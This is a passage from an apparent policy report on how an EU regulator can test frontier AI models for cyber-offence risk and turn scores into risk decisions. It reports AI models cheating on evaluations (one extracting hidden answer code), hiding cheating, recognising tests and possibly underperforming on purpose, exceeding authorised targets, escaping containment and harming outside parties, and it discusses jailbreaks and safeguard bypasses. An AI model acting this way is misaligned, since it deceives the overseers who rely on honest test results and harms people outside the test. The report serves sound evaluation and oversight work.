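Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW also made this mistaken comparison. The comparable scores, both from the Standard harness, are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Sol would probably also have scored much higher with OpenAI's functions, an effect that OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported for Sol in July.

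The 62.7% score shows how Astra compares with other providers' models under identical, minimal conditions, while the 99.9% score shows what it can do with the functions its provider built for it. A regulator should report both scores with their labels, as ARC Prize now does on its leaderboard. The regulator should rank models by the first score and estimate risk from the second, because a criminal who pays for the service can use the provider's functions too.

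The EU is one of ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which publishes joint guidance on testing. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly advises testers to always score the outputs of different models in the same way, but allows them to adapt the prompts and settings to each model when they want to find out what it can do. Model M therefore needs two series of runs, one with the set-up that the AI Office uses for every model and one with the best set-up the testers can find.

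### Finding the best set-up

Elicitation is the search for that best set-up. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), offers a procedure for it. Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who would misuse the model in the risk scenario. The group in Model M's scenario has no expert staff, but it could download a hacking harness that an expert wrote. The testers should therefore use the best tools such a group could find or buy, not only those it could build.

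Testers usually try many prompts and keep the one that works best. If they do this on the same tasks that produce the final score, the chosen prompt will have done well partly by luck, and the score will be too high. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, about 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With 20 company networks, that would leave only four to six for the final score. If the contractor has also published 20 similar networks, the testers can tune on those and keep all 20 private ones for the final runs. They should watch for prompts that work only because the model has memorised the public networks.

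The computing budget matters more than it used to. According to AISI, extra budget rarely changed results until recently because models got stuck early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* now argues that a single score doesn't show how much computing the testers allowed. The Decoder reports that AISI ran models on seven benchmarks with different budgets, and that more computing raised success rates by up to 25%. Newer models gained the most, so keeping the same cap for years can make progress look slower than it is.

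The testers should therefore report scores at several budgets. Suppose Model M breaks into 3 of the 20 networks with €10 of computing per network, 6 with €100 and still 6 with €1,000 (illustrative figures). The score stopped rising after €100, so 6 is a fair estimate of what the model can do with this set-up. If it had broken into 9 with €1,000, the testers would know only that the limit is 9 or more. A group that hopes to extort money from a hospital could easily afford €1,000.

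The record should also include smaller settings, such as reasoning effort and the randomness of the model's answers. Even with randomness set to zero, answers can vary because of how the provider's computers process requests. The Network also warns that a model may run in a degraded state, for example because the company hosting it has compressed it to save money. Testers can detect this by first running a few tasks with known results and investigating any large difference from the published scores.

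### Attempts, scoring and human baselines

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 10% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%. The relevant figure depends on the risk scenario. If a group can attack again after every failure, 65% is the better measure of the risk, but if the first failed attempt alerts the hospital, 10% is closer.

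An average success rate isn't enough to calculate the second number. Suppose Model M has a 20% chance per attempt on half of the networks and no chance on the rest. Its average is again 10%, but with ten attempts it would break into only about 45% of the networks. The testers should therefore keep the result of every attempt on every network.

The scoring rule has to define success just as precisely. Model M may log in to 9 networks as an ordinary user but take control of the main server in only 6 (illustrative). The risk model should use the second figure, because an ordinary user usually can't encrypt a hospital's files. Testers often use another language model to grade written answers. They should also have people grade a sample of those answers, because an error by the grading model can affect every score.

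Human baselines can use very different groups of people. AISI compares models' answers with those of experts, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, and explains that these experts had doctorates or equivalent professional experience. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. It compared Astra's number of moves with the median among players who completed each level, and Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels. The median excludes people who gave up on a level, so this baseline is stricter than an average person's performance. For Model M, the record should state who the novices and professional testers were, how long they had, what tools they used, and how many dropped out.

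### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Some of Sol's apparent successes came from exploiting the test. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

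| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the figure estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Tasks the model completes within the rules |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Tasks it completes in the runs where METR found no cheating |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable | Tasks where it passes the check by any means |

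The lowest figure may be too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. In the highest, reading the answer counts the same as doing the work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

A regulator should use 11.3 hours to compare Sol with earlier models, since METR scored those by the same rule. It should print "over 270 hours" beside that figure and state that the test could not establish a reliable upper limit, so that officials can't use the lower figure to clear the model against a threshold of, say, 50 hours. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the general trend and on scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's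 text before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

AISI defines cheating as an action outside the scope of the task, and every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The rates in its cyber tests ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder, with no clear link to how capable the model was. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Testers therefore have to read the logs of what the model did, using software to flag suspicious runs if there are thousands.

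In cyber offence, some cheating is itself evidence of danger. Suppose Model M seems to break into 7 of the 20 networks, but in one case it read the password in a file the contractor had left there by mistake. The task was faulty, so that run doesn't count and the score is 6. If Model M had instead broken out of its own machine and taken over the scoring server, the run would still not count as a break-in, but the assessors would have learned something more worrying than the score. They should report such cases separately, and record the exact instructions they gave the model, because METR believes that the wording affects how often a model cheats.

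### How sure a score can be

Suppose testers give Model M 50 independent runs on the simulated hospital network, and it encrypts the test files in 20 of them. The observed success rate is 40%, but if the testers repeated the 50 runs, they might get 17 or 24 successes. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If many teams ran the same exercise and each calculated an interval the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

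A common formula, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate *p*, the number of runs *n* and the constant *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a model succeeds in 20 of 50 runs, the confidence interval for its success rate is about 28% to 54%. With 80 successes in 200 runs, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many runs.

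If Model M fails in all 50 runs, its observed success rate is 0%, but its true rate could still be nearly 6%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which 50 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05 gives *p* = 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation. At 5.8%, criminals who got inside 100 hospitals would still encrypt the files of about six. The testers would need 299 runs without a success to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

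All of these figures apply to one simulated hospital network. Running the test 5,000 times would let the testers measure Model M's success rate on that network to within about 1.4 percentage points, but it wouldn't show how the model would do on another hospital's network. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of tasks in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar tasks. NIST shows that two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second. A regulator nearly always wants to know the second, because real attacks will be on networks that weren't in the test.

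More runs per task reduce only part of the uncertainty about generalised accuracy. If *T* is the number of tasks and *R* the number of runs on each, the standard error of the average success rate is √(*B*/*T* + *W*/(*T* × *R*)). *B* is the variance between tasks, because some are harder than others, and *W* is the variance between runs on the same task. Increasing *R* reduces only the second term. In this illustration, both variances are 0.12:

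| Networks | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 6.0 |

Going from 10 to 100 runs per network barely helps, while doubling the number of networks helps a lot, even with the same total number of runs. But networks are the expensive part. Each costs €15,000 to build, based on the €300,000 assumed earlier for 20 networks.

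The 20 company networks have the same problem. Model M broke into 6 of them, or 30%, and the 95% interval for networks of this kind is about 15% to 52%. The capability threshold of 10 out of 20, or 50%, is just inside that interval. On this evidence alone, the assessors can't rule out that Model M would reach the threshold on another 20 networks built to the same specification, and more runs on the original 20 wouldn't change that.

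Testers can save money by stopping early on tasks where the result is already clear. According to its list of publications, AISI has released a tool for this, optstop, which continues testing where uncertainty is high. Testers have to fix the stopping rule in advance, because otherwise they could stop when the score suits them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if something in the task suggests a test, such as a company called "Example Corp" or a network with no traffic. It could follow rules more carefully than usual or deliberately perform below its ability. METR observed Sol reasoning about its test environment. In an April 2026 AISI experiment, an AI agent inside a closed environment identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite the institute's countermeasures.

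No single check can rule out such behaviour, but testers have several partial ones:

- They can remove the cues, for example by adding realistic names and traffic, and see whether the results change.
- They can compare the model's behaviour in the test with the provider's records of ordinary use.
- They can look for odd patterns, such as a model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones of the same type.
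- They can train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score jumps by more than such a short course could teach, it probably had the ability before.
- They can read its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The absence of such remarks proves little, as the Network notes.

Results on how a model tends to behave depend especially heavily on the situations tested. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that, without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests used different situations, so both results can be correct, and neither proves that Astra recognised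 a test. But an official who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have misjudged how Astra behaved in the situations AISI tested.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If the next model misbehaves much less, it may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think an ordinary test before release can determine which, because that would take deep access to the provider's internal systems. When assessing loss of control, the AI Office should therefore treat a clean test result as weak evidence of safety unless its evaluators had that kind of access.

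### Keeping the test contained

In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the isolation of the test from the outside world failed. The AI Office should therefore do its own check of the isolation before each series of runs, even if a contractor or provider guarantees it.

In a later incident at AISI, agents in a routine cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the providers' cyber filters to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. Realistic conditions give a better measurement, but they also remove the safeguards that prevent mistakes from affecting anyone outside the test.

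For Model M, the testers should begin without an internet connection and supply an offline copy of the manuals and tools an attacker would look up. They should record the missing connection as a gap that may lower the score. Before the first run, a person who didn't build the environment should try to connect to outside systems from within it. That person should also check that every password works only inside the test and that no simulated target shares a name or address with a real organisation. During the runs, someone on duty must be able to stop all of them at once. Any change to the configuration means repeating the checks.

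Models can help with this work, and AISI has used frontier models to search its research platform for configuration errors. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench measures whether an agent can break out of a common type of isolated environment. If Model M does well on that test, the testers need stronger isolation before they give the model any hacking task.

### Testing the safeguards

The runs on the 20 networks measure what Model M can do. Testing how hard it is to get past the model's safeguards is a separate exercise that needs its own testers, budget and measures. If a team mixes the two, it can't tell whether the model failed to break into a network because it lacked the ability or because it refused. AISI staff reviewed 6,390 records of test runs and found both refusals and faulty tools, according to AISI's post on the forum LessWrong. The Code therefore requires signatories to give evaluators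 access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

The Code requires signatories to test whether their safeguards work under attack, such as from jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) or further training that removes the refusals. As with any red team, the record should give the testers' skills and hours, but automation can quickly reduce the effort an attack takes. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces general-purpose jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

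There is no agreed way to report such results. In June 2026 the research organisation GovAI, a subcontractor on the Commission's CBRN lot, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report with seven recommendations. Under these, providers would report their safeguards' performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk. They would also report how easily testers got around the safeguards and how well the model performed afterwards. Finally, they would report how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would look perfect.

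GovAI also wants a separate result for each major way a provider offers the model, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. Providers would state how their safeguards become stricter as the model's uplift grows, and how they reassess them after new findings. Vetted scientists could get a less restricted version with more oversight. The report sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several results to show which kinds of attacker a set of safeguards can withstand. Officials could read these levels easily, but a good overall level could hide a weak point, so the separate results should stay visible.

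Although GovAI wrote its proposals for biology, most of them suit cyber offence as well. For Model M, the safeguard record could look like this (illustrative):

| Measure | Public service | Trusted-access version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful test requests blocked | 97% | 60% |
| Legitimate security requests blocked | 8% | 1% |
| Red team's time to a reliable bypass | 30 hours, two specialists | 4 hours, two specialists |
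| Networks broken into after the bypass, out of 20 | 5 | 8 |

The public service blocks nearly all harmful requests, but two specialists need less than a week to remove most of the protection. How much this raises the residual risk depends on how many attackers have such skills or can buy the bypass.

### What the institutes advise

The Network's guidance has the widest backing, since the EU, the UK and the US are all members. Besides the advice on elicitation, it recommends starting with small trial runs, numbering every version of the test code, and keeping complete logs of the model's and the grader's outputs. But it covers only existing automated tests, mainly questions whose answers software can grade. It leaves out agentic tests, safeguard tests, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Many of its practices carry over to the 20 networks,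 but the AI Office and its Lot 6 contractor will have to write the rules for agentic tests largely themselves.

American guidance comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft is voluntary and covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. The Network's guidance builds on it and has a similar scope. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, helps organisations design assessments for their own purposes. That suits a company choosing an AI system, but a regulator that needs comparable results would have to set most of the design choices for everyone.

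AISI says its Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, describes the parts of an evaluation platform and links to open-source code so that other organisations can build their own. A newer tool, Transect, helps testers follow long agent runs and check their interpretation against the record. The AI Office could use such tools without adopting British thresholds or conclusions. Using the same software would also make it easier to repeat a test in London or Washington.

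### The stop list

Testers will find faults in almost every series of runs. Many need only a note, but the faults below make a result unusable for at least one purpose until someone fixes them and repeats the affected runs. Some faults affect only certain results. For example, if the budget was too small, a success is still reliable evidence but a failure is not.

| Fault | What the assessors can't use |
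|---|---|
| Nobody knows which version ran, or the provider changed it during the test | The whole result |
| Nobody recorded whether the safeguards were on | The result as evidence of either ability or protection |
| The isolation failed, or nobody verified it | Any score from the affected runs; all testing stops at once |
| Testers tuned the prompt on the final tasks | The score as an estimate for new tasks |
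| Many runs reached the budget limit while still making progress | A low score; successes still count |
| Refusals, broken tools or a degraded model counted as inability | A low score |
| Some tasks were impossible to solve | The total, until testers remove those tasks and recalculate the threshold |
| Logs are missing, or nobody checked them for cheating | A high score |
| Nobody compared the automated grader with human graders | Every score it gave |
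| Signs of deliberate underperformance remain unexplained | The claim that the model lacks the ability |
| Two models ran under different set-ups | Any ranking of the two |

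## Turning results into a risk estimate and a decision

After the assessors discard the runs that fail the stop list, they still have to turn Model M's scores into the probabilities the risk model needs. On the simulated hospital network, Model M encrypted the test files in 20 of 50 runs, or 40% (like all figures for Model M, this is illustrative). But according to the workshop's baseline, criminal groups that get inside a hospital already encrypt the files half the time without AI. The assessors therefore keep 0.5 for this step, because entering 0.4 would imply that Model M makes criminals worse at it, and a group that works better without the model can ignore it. Even 0.5 may be too low, because a group and a model together could do better than either alone, which this test doesn't measure.

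### From a score to a probability

Assessors rely on experts to link a test score to the probability that an attack step succeeds. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for one step, in which a cybercrime group writes malware and installs it in a large company's systems. They used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team needed for each. For each of five puzzles, which had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours, experts estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. Without AI, the chance was 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark, which still left a 35–60% chance of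 failure.

Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers dropped the answers of two who had misunderstood what was being asked. The experts had discussed the puzzles in two separate groups, and on the fourth puzzle three people in one group settled on 55–60% and two in the other on 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a strong model would help them a lot. The second thought that isolated puzzles are a poor guide to real malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Both groups had the same information about the model but disagreed about what it meant outside the test. Murray and colleagues call this the inference gap and argue that more puzzles of the same kind won't close it. They recommend tests that more closely resemble the real step, such as uplift studies.

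A model can also score highly on a step that wasn't holding attackers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give phishing as an example. Language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of phishing fell suddenly when a provider of free domain names shut down, which suggests that the supply of cheap web addresses limited the number of attacks more than the quality of the writing did. These figures are old, and criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology, as the paper acknowledges. It also lists what makes adoption likely: lower costs, more victims at once, less need for skill, and a better chance of evading defences. Assessors can use that list when estimating how many more attempts Model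 M would cause.

A score can also understate what a model can do. In 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI also gave the model a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take people an estimated 20 hours, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. If the model had a 73% chance of completing each step, it would finish the attack about once in 24,000 attempts. It finished in 3 of 10, which requires an average success rate of about 96% per step, so either most steps were easier than the puzzles or the model must have recovered from its mistakes.

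### What widens the range

Experts should give a range for each step, because the test differs from a real attack in several ways:

- Easier targets: AISI's test networks lacked the defensive software that many real networks have. This lowers the bottom of the range.
- Missing defenders: nobody in those networks fought back, and the model paid no price for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Model M's 20 networks have no defenders either, but neither do some hospitals at three in the morning, so the assessors shouldn't lower the estimate too far.
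- Defenders who adapt: hospitals may respond to AI-assisted attacks with better tools of their own. Murray and colleagues leave this out of their cyber models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster.
- Stronger elicitation: as Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out, the testers' set-up is only one of many that attackers could build. A better one would raise the top of the range.

The upper end of a risk estimate can change within weeks. About a month after the first tests, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, that difference could be chance. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI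 is now building tests with active defences, which would let assessors replace some guesses about defenders with measurements (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*).

### Model M's added harm

The assessors now fill in the risk model a second time, on the assumption that every group can use Model M without its safeguards.

| Part of the path | Baseline | With Model M | Reason for the change |
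|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 300 | 50 groups instead of 40, with 6 attempts each instead of 5 |
| Finding a usable flaw | 0.5 | 0.6 | The model found planted flaws that novices missed |
| Getting in | 0.2 | 0.4 (range 0.25 to 0.6) | It broke into 6 of 20 company networks |
| Spreading and encrypting | 0.5 | 0.5 | It did no better than the groups already do |
| Harm per success | €4 million | €4 million | No test covers this |

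The workshop's experts had said that a score of 10 networks would mean a real chance of about 0.45. For a score of 6 they choose 0.4, only slightly less, because the harder networks in the test have defences that few hospitals can afford. They set the low end at 0.25 by assuming that the score means little outside the test, and the high end at 0.6 by assuming that hospitals are poorly defended and attackers have a better set-up than the testers had.

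With the middle values, 300 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 gives 36 successful attacks a year. At €4 million each, they cost €144 million, which is €104 million more than the baseline. The added harm falls to €50 million if the chance of getting in is 0.25 and rises to €176 million if it is 0.6.

This range reflects uncertainty about only one step. The added harm would be €56 million if Model M attracted no extra attempts, and €152 million with 400 attempts. The assessors should vary every input in this way, because the number of attempts affects the result here almost as much as the chance of getting in, and no test of the model measures that number well.

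### What the safeguards remove

SaferAI's published cyber models also assume that attackers have full access. Murray and colleagues suggest that assessors could account for safeguards by multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets around them. If 30% of the groups get unrestricted access to Model M and the rest gain nothing from it, the safeguards remove 70% of the €104 million, leaving a residual risk of about €31 million a year. The baseline of €40 million stays the same, because those attacks would happen without Model M.

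The 97% of harmful requests that the public service blocked in the safeguard test is the wrong figure here, because what matters is how many groups get through in the end. Nobody knows how many could buy a bypass, so the assessors put the reduction anywhere between 40% and 85%. Combining this range with the one for getting in gives these residual risks:

| Chance of getting in | Safeguards remove 40% | Safeguards remove 70% | Safeguards remove 85% |
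|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | €30 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| 0.4 | €62 million | €31 million | €16 million |
| 0.6 | €106 million | €53 million | €26 million |

The central estimate is below the €50 million threshold, and the upper end is above it. If the assessors give each middle value a weight of one half and each extreme a quarter, and treat the two inputs as independent, the chance that the residual risk exceeds the threshold is about 31%. The average is then €37 million, compared with €31 million from the middle values alone, because the high values pull it up. This effect was much stronger in SaferAI's ransomware study, where the human experts' average lay above the middle half of their distribution. The threshold is for expected harm, which is an average, so the record should state whether "central estimate" means the average or the result of the middle values.

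The two inputs probably aren't independent. Groups that can defeat the safeguards are likely also better than most at breaking into networks, so the 30% with access may cause more than 30% of the added harm. Safeguards can also fail for everyone at once. If someone posts a working bypass online, the reduction could fall from 70% to almost nothing in a day, and the added harm would run at €104 million a year until the provider fixed the problem.

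### When averaging is wrong

Combining test results into one score can hide the weakness that an attacker would use. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. Their Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard from September 2026, scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted by the Code's four risks. A higher score means safer behaviour.

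The team first ran each item in its published form but left these results out of the final score, because models may have memorised public questions. It then changed the wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, it placed the request in an invented work situation with documents and a conversation history. The average score counts all the altered versions. The worst-case score averages the lowest result for each item.

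All 18 models scored 14.8 to 36.6 points lower under the worst-case rule. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72.4, but their worst-case scores were 35.8 and 50.3. An official who saw only the averages would have treated the two models alike, although a persistent user can get harmful answers from Llama much more easily.

Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that answers safely 90% of the time, at random and whatever the wording, would answer all five versions of a request safely only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Its score would fall by 31 points even though it had no particular weak spot. Assessors can therefore compare worst-case scores only if every model faced the same number of versions. Some altered requests may also no longer have tested the original harm. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample preserved it, but only 67% of the sampled requests on manipulation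 did.

The dashboard can also combine the safety score *s* with a capability score *c* as *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where the user chooses the weight *w*. In an illustrative example with *w* at 0.5, a capable model with *s* = 80 and *c* = 58 gets 58 points, while a weak one with *s* = 60 and *c* = 20 gets 69. The weak model ranks higher although it behaves worse, because it can do less damage. Taking capability into account is reasonable, but the ranking depends on a weight that nobody can measure. Emmerson and colleagues do not present the index as a complete measure of systemic risk or of compliance. In their survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood whether a higher or lower score was better, but only 10 said they understood what the score doesn't represent.

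Averaging results is wrong when an attacker can choose the conditions, because a group that wants to attack hospitals will keep trying until it finds wording that works. For the five configurations of Model M in the scoping example, the average would be 5.4 networks, which doesn't match the result for any version people can use. Averaging across different risks is also wrong, because strong resistance to manipulation doesn't make up for help with a pathogen. An average is appropriate when harm accumulates over many ordinary uses and nobody is searching for the worst case, such as when a model accidentally gives customers faulty software.

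Assessors should also be careful about averaging experts' estimates. The average of the five estimates for the fourth Cybench puzzle is 48%, which none of the experts believed. When experts split into two groups like this, assessors should run the calculation once with each group's figures. If both results lead to the same decision, they can record the disagreement and move on.

### When two tests disagree

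Suppose Model M breaks into 14 of the 20 published company networks but only 6 of the 20 private ones. If both sets were equally hard for the model, a gap this large would appear by chance about 1 time in 40. The assessors shouldn't average the two results and report 10 out of 20.

When a model scores higher on public test networks than on private ones, assessors should first check that both series of tests used the same model version, tools and budget, and then look for faults in the private networks. If they find none, contamination is the likely explanation, and the private score is the better guide to how the model would perform on a network it hasn't seen.

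How much a result should change the assessors' estimate depends on how much more likely the result is if the model is dangerous than if it isn't. Suppose they start out thinking that Model M's true rate of breaking into new networks is equally likely to be 50% or 30%. The high public score is weak evidence because a model that has seen the networks could reach it at either rate, so they might judge it 1.5 times as likely at 50% as at 30%. The private score is stronger evidence. A model would break into 6 or fewer of 20 networks about 6% of the time if its true rate were 50%, and about 61% of the time if it were 30%. Together, the two results reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 12%.

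But this assumes that the private test works. If there is a 20% chance that a hidden fault would produce a low score regardless of the model's ability, the probability rises to 35%. The assessors may then learn more from an independent check of the networks than from another series of runs.

If instead the private score is high and the public score is low, the assessors should give more weight to the high score. Many faults in a test can hide an ability, but if the logs show no cheating, a model that took control of 12 undisclosed networks must have some ability to do so.

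Several tests that agree can also provide less evidence than they seem to if they share a weakness. Five sets of hacking puzzles without defenders, for example, provide little more evidence than one set about attacks on defended hospitals. Murray and colleagues recommend combining methods whose weaknesses are independent. For Model M, these could be the network test, a small trial with novices, and police reports on how criminals already use similar models.

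### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. It breaks a main claim down into subclaims until each one rests on evidence that someone can check. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases in their research and governance, according to Murray and colleagues.

The provider of Model M could claim that the public service adds less than €50 million a year to the harm from hospital attacks. To support this, it could argue that groups without experts can't bypass the safeguards, that it detects and closes any published bypass within two days, that criminals can't take over the accounts of trusted customers, and that nobody can steal the model. The evidence might be a red-team report, records of past bypasses, an audit of customer checks and a security review.

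An official can follow a safety case without understanding a simulation, and a critic can challenge one subclaim at a time. The burden of proof is on the provider, which knows its own systems best. A safety case also works when no one can estimate a yearly frequency. For loss of control, for example, the provider could argue that the model has no access to its own weights and that two separate systems monitor everything it does.

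However, someone writing a safety case wants to reach a particular conclusion and may leave out dangers that don't fit it. For example, the argument for Model M omits the newer version that only the provider's staff use. Murray and colleagues see this as the main difference from their own method, which is meant to map all the important scenarios rather than support one line of argument.

Small doubts about subclaims also add up. If the main claim depends on ten independent subclaims and the assessors are 95% sure of each, they can be only about 60% sure that all ten hold. To be 95% sure of the main claim, they would need to be about 99.5% sure of every subclaim, and evidence about AI models rarely supports that much confidence. The subclaims usually aren't independent either, because one dishonest employee could make several of them false at once.

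The two approaches work well together. The provider can submit a safety case, while the AI Office makes its own estimate and uses the risk model to look for scenarios the safety case has missed. Where a calculation makes little sense, as with loss of control, the decision can rely more on the safety case, but someone outside the provider should then write the strongest case against it.

### Choosing a decision rule

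Model M's result leads to different decisions under different rules, so officials have to choose the rule before they see the estimate, just as they did with the threshold.

| Rule | The model passes if | Model M | Cost when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | The central estimate is below €50 million | Passes with €31 million | Hospitals and patients suffer up to €56 million a year above the threshold |
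| Upper bound | The top of the range is below €50 million | Fails with €106 million | Customers lose a useful model that may add only €7.5 million |
| Safety margin | The central estimate, multiplied by a fixed factor, is below €50 million | Passes with a factor of 1.5 (€47 million), fails with a factor of 2 (€62 million) | Either of the above, depending on the factor |

The rules also affect how providers behave. If only the central estimate counts, a provider has no reason to pay for better tests, because uncertainty doesn't count against it. Under the upper-bound rule, a provider benefits from narrowing the range, but it can do that by using overconfident experts as well as by gathering good evidence. A fixed margin is simple to apply, but it is the same for a model assessors have studied for a year and one they have hardly tested.

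With a 31% chance that the residual risk exceeds the threshold, intervention is worthwhile if wrongly accepting Model M would be more than about 2.2 times as bad as wrongly restricting it (0.69 ÷ 0.31). This test uses the kind of estimate that Murray and colleagues suggest decision-makers may prefer, the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. Officials can apply it even if they can't say exactly how bad either mistake would be.

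If a model runs on the provider's servers, the AI Office can correct a wrong acceptance within weeks, so it can defensibly use the central estimate as long as the assessors keep looking for better evidence. The AI Office should use the upper bound where a mistake is irreversible, as with open weights, or where a single event could cause more than €1 billion of harm. Model M therefore also needs a separate check against the limits for rare, severe attacks, which the €31 million figure doesn't include.

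### From the estimate to a response

The result then determines which of five responses the AI Office chooses. This scheme is a proposal.

| Result | Response | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The whole range is below the threshold | Accept | The AI Office records the result and takes no further action for now |
| The whole range is below the threshold, but only while a particular safeguard or restriction lasts | Accept with conditions | The provider commits to keeping it in place and reporting any failure |
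| The central estimate is below the threshold and the upper end is at or above it | Demand evidence | The AI Office names the uncertain input, the evidence it wants and a deadline |
| The central estimate is at or above the threshold | Require mitigation | The provider reduces the risk, and the assessors test again |
| The whole range is above the threshold, or waiting could allow severe and irreversible harm | Restrict | The provider limits access or withdraws the model |

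The last two responses may need a formal request under Article 93, so the evaluation that supports them has to meet that article's conditions. A finding on compliance is separate from the decision about risk. Even if the AI Office accepts the risk, the provider may have breached its duties by not stating whether Model M had tools in the provider's own hacking test.

Model M falls in the third row, and the assessors can calculate what evidence would decide the case. If the provider showed that its safeguards remove at least 72% of the added harm, the residual risk would stay below €50 million even if the chance of getting in were 0.6. If the safeguards were at their weakest, the chance of getting in would have to be 0.34 or less to keep the risk below that level. Better evidence on safeguards is cheaper to obtain, because measuring the chance of getting in directly would take an uplift study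 with more than a hundred teams. The AI Office could therefore ask for a second red-team exercise with people who have no expert skills but have money to buy a bypass.

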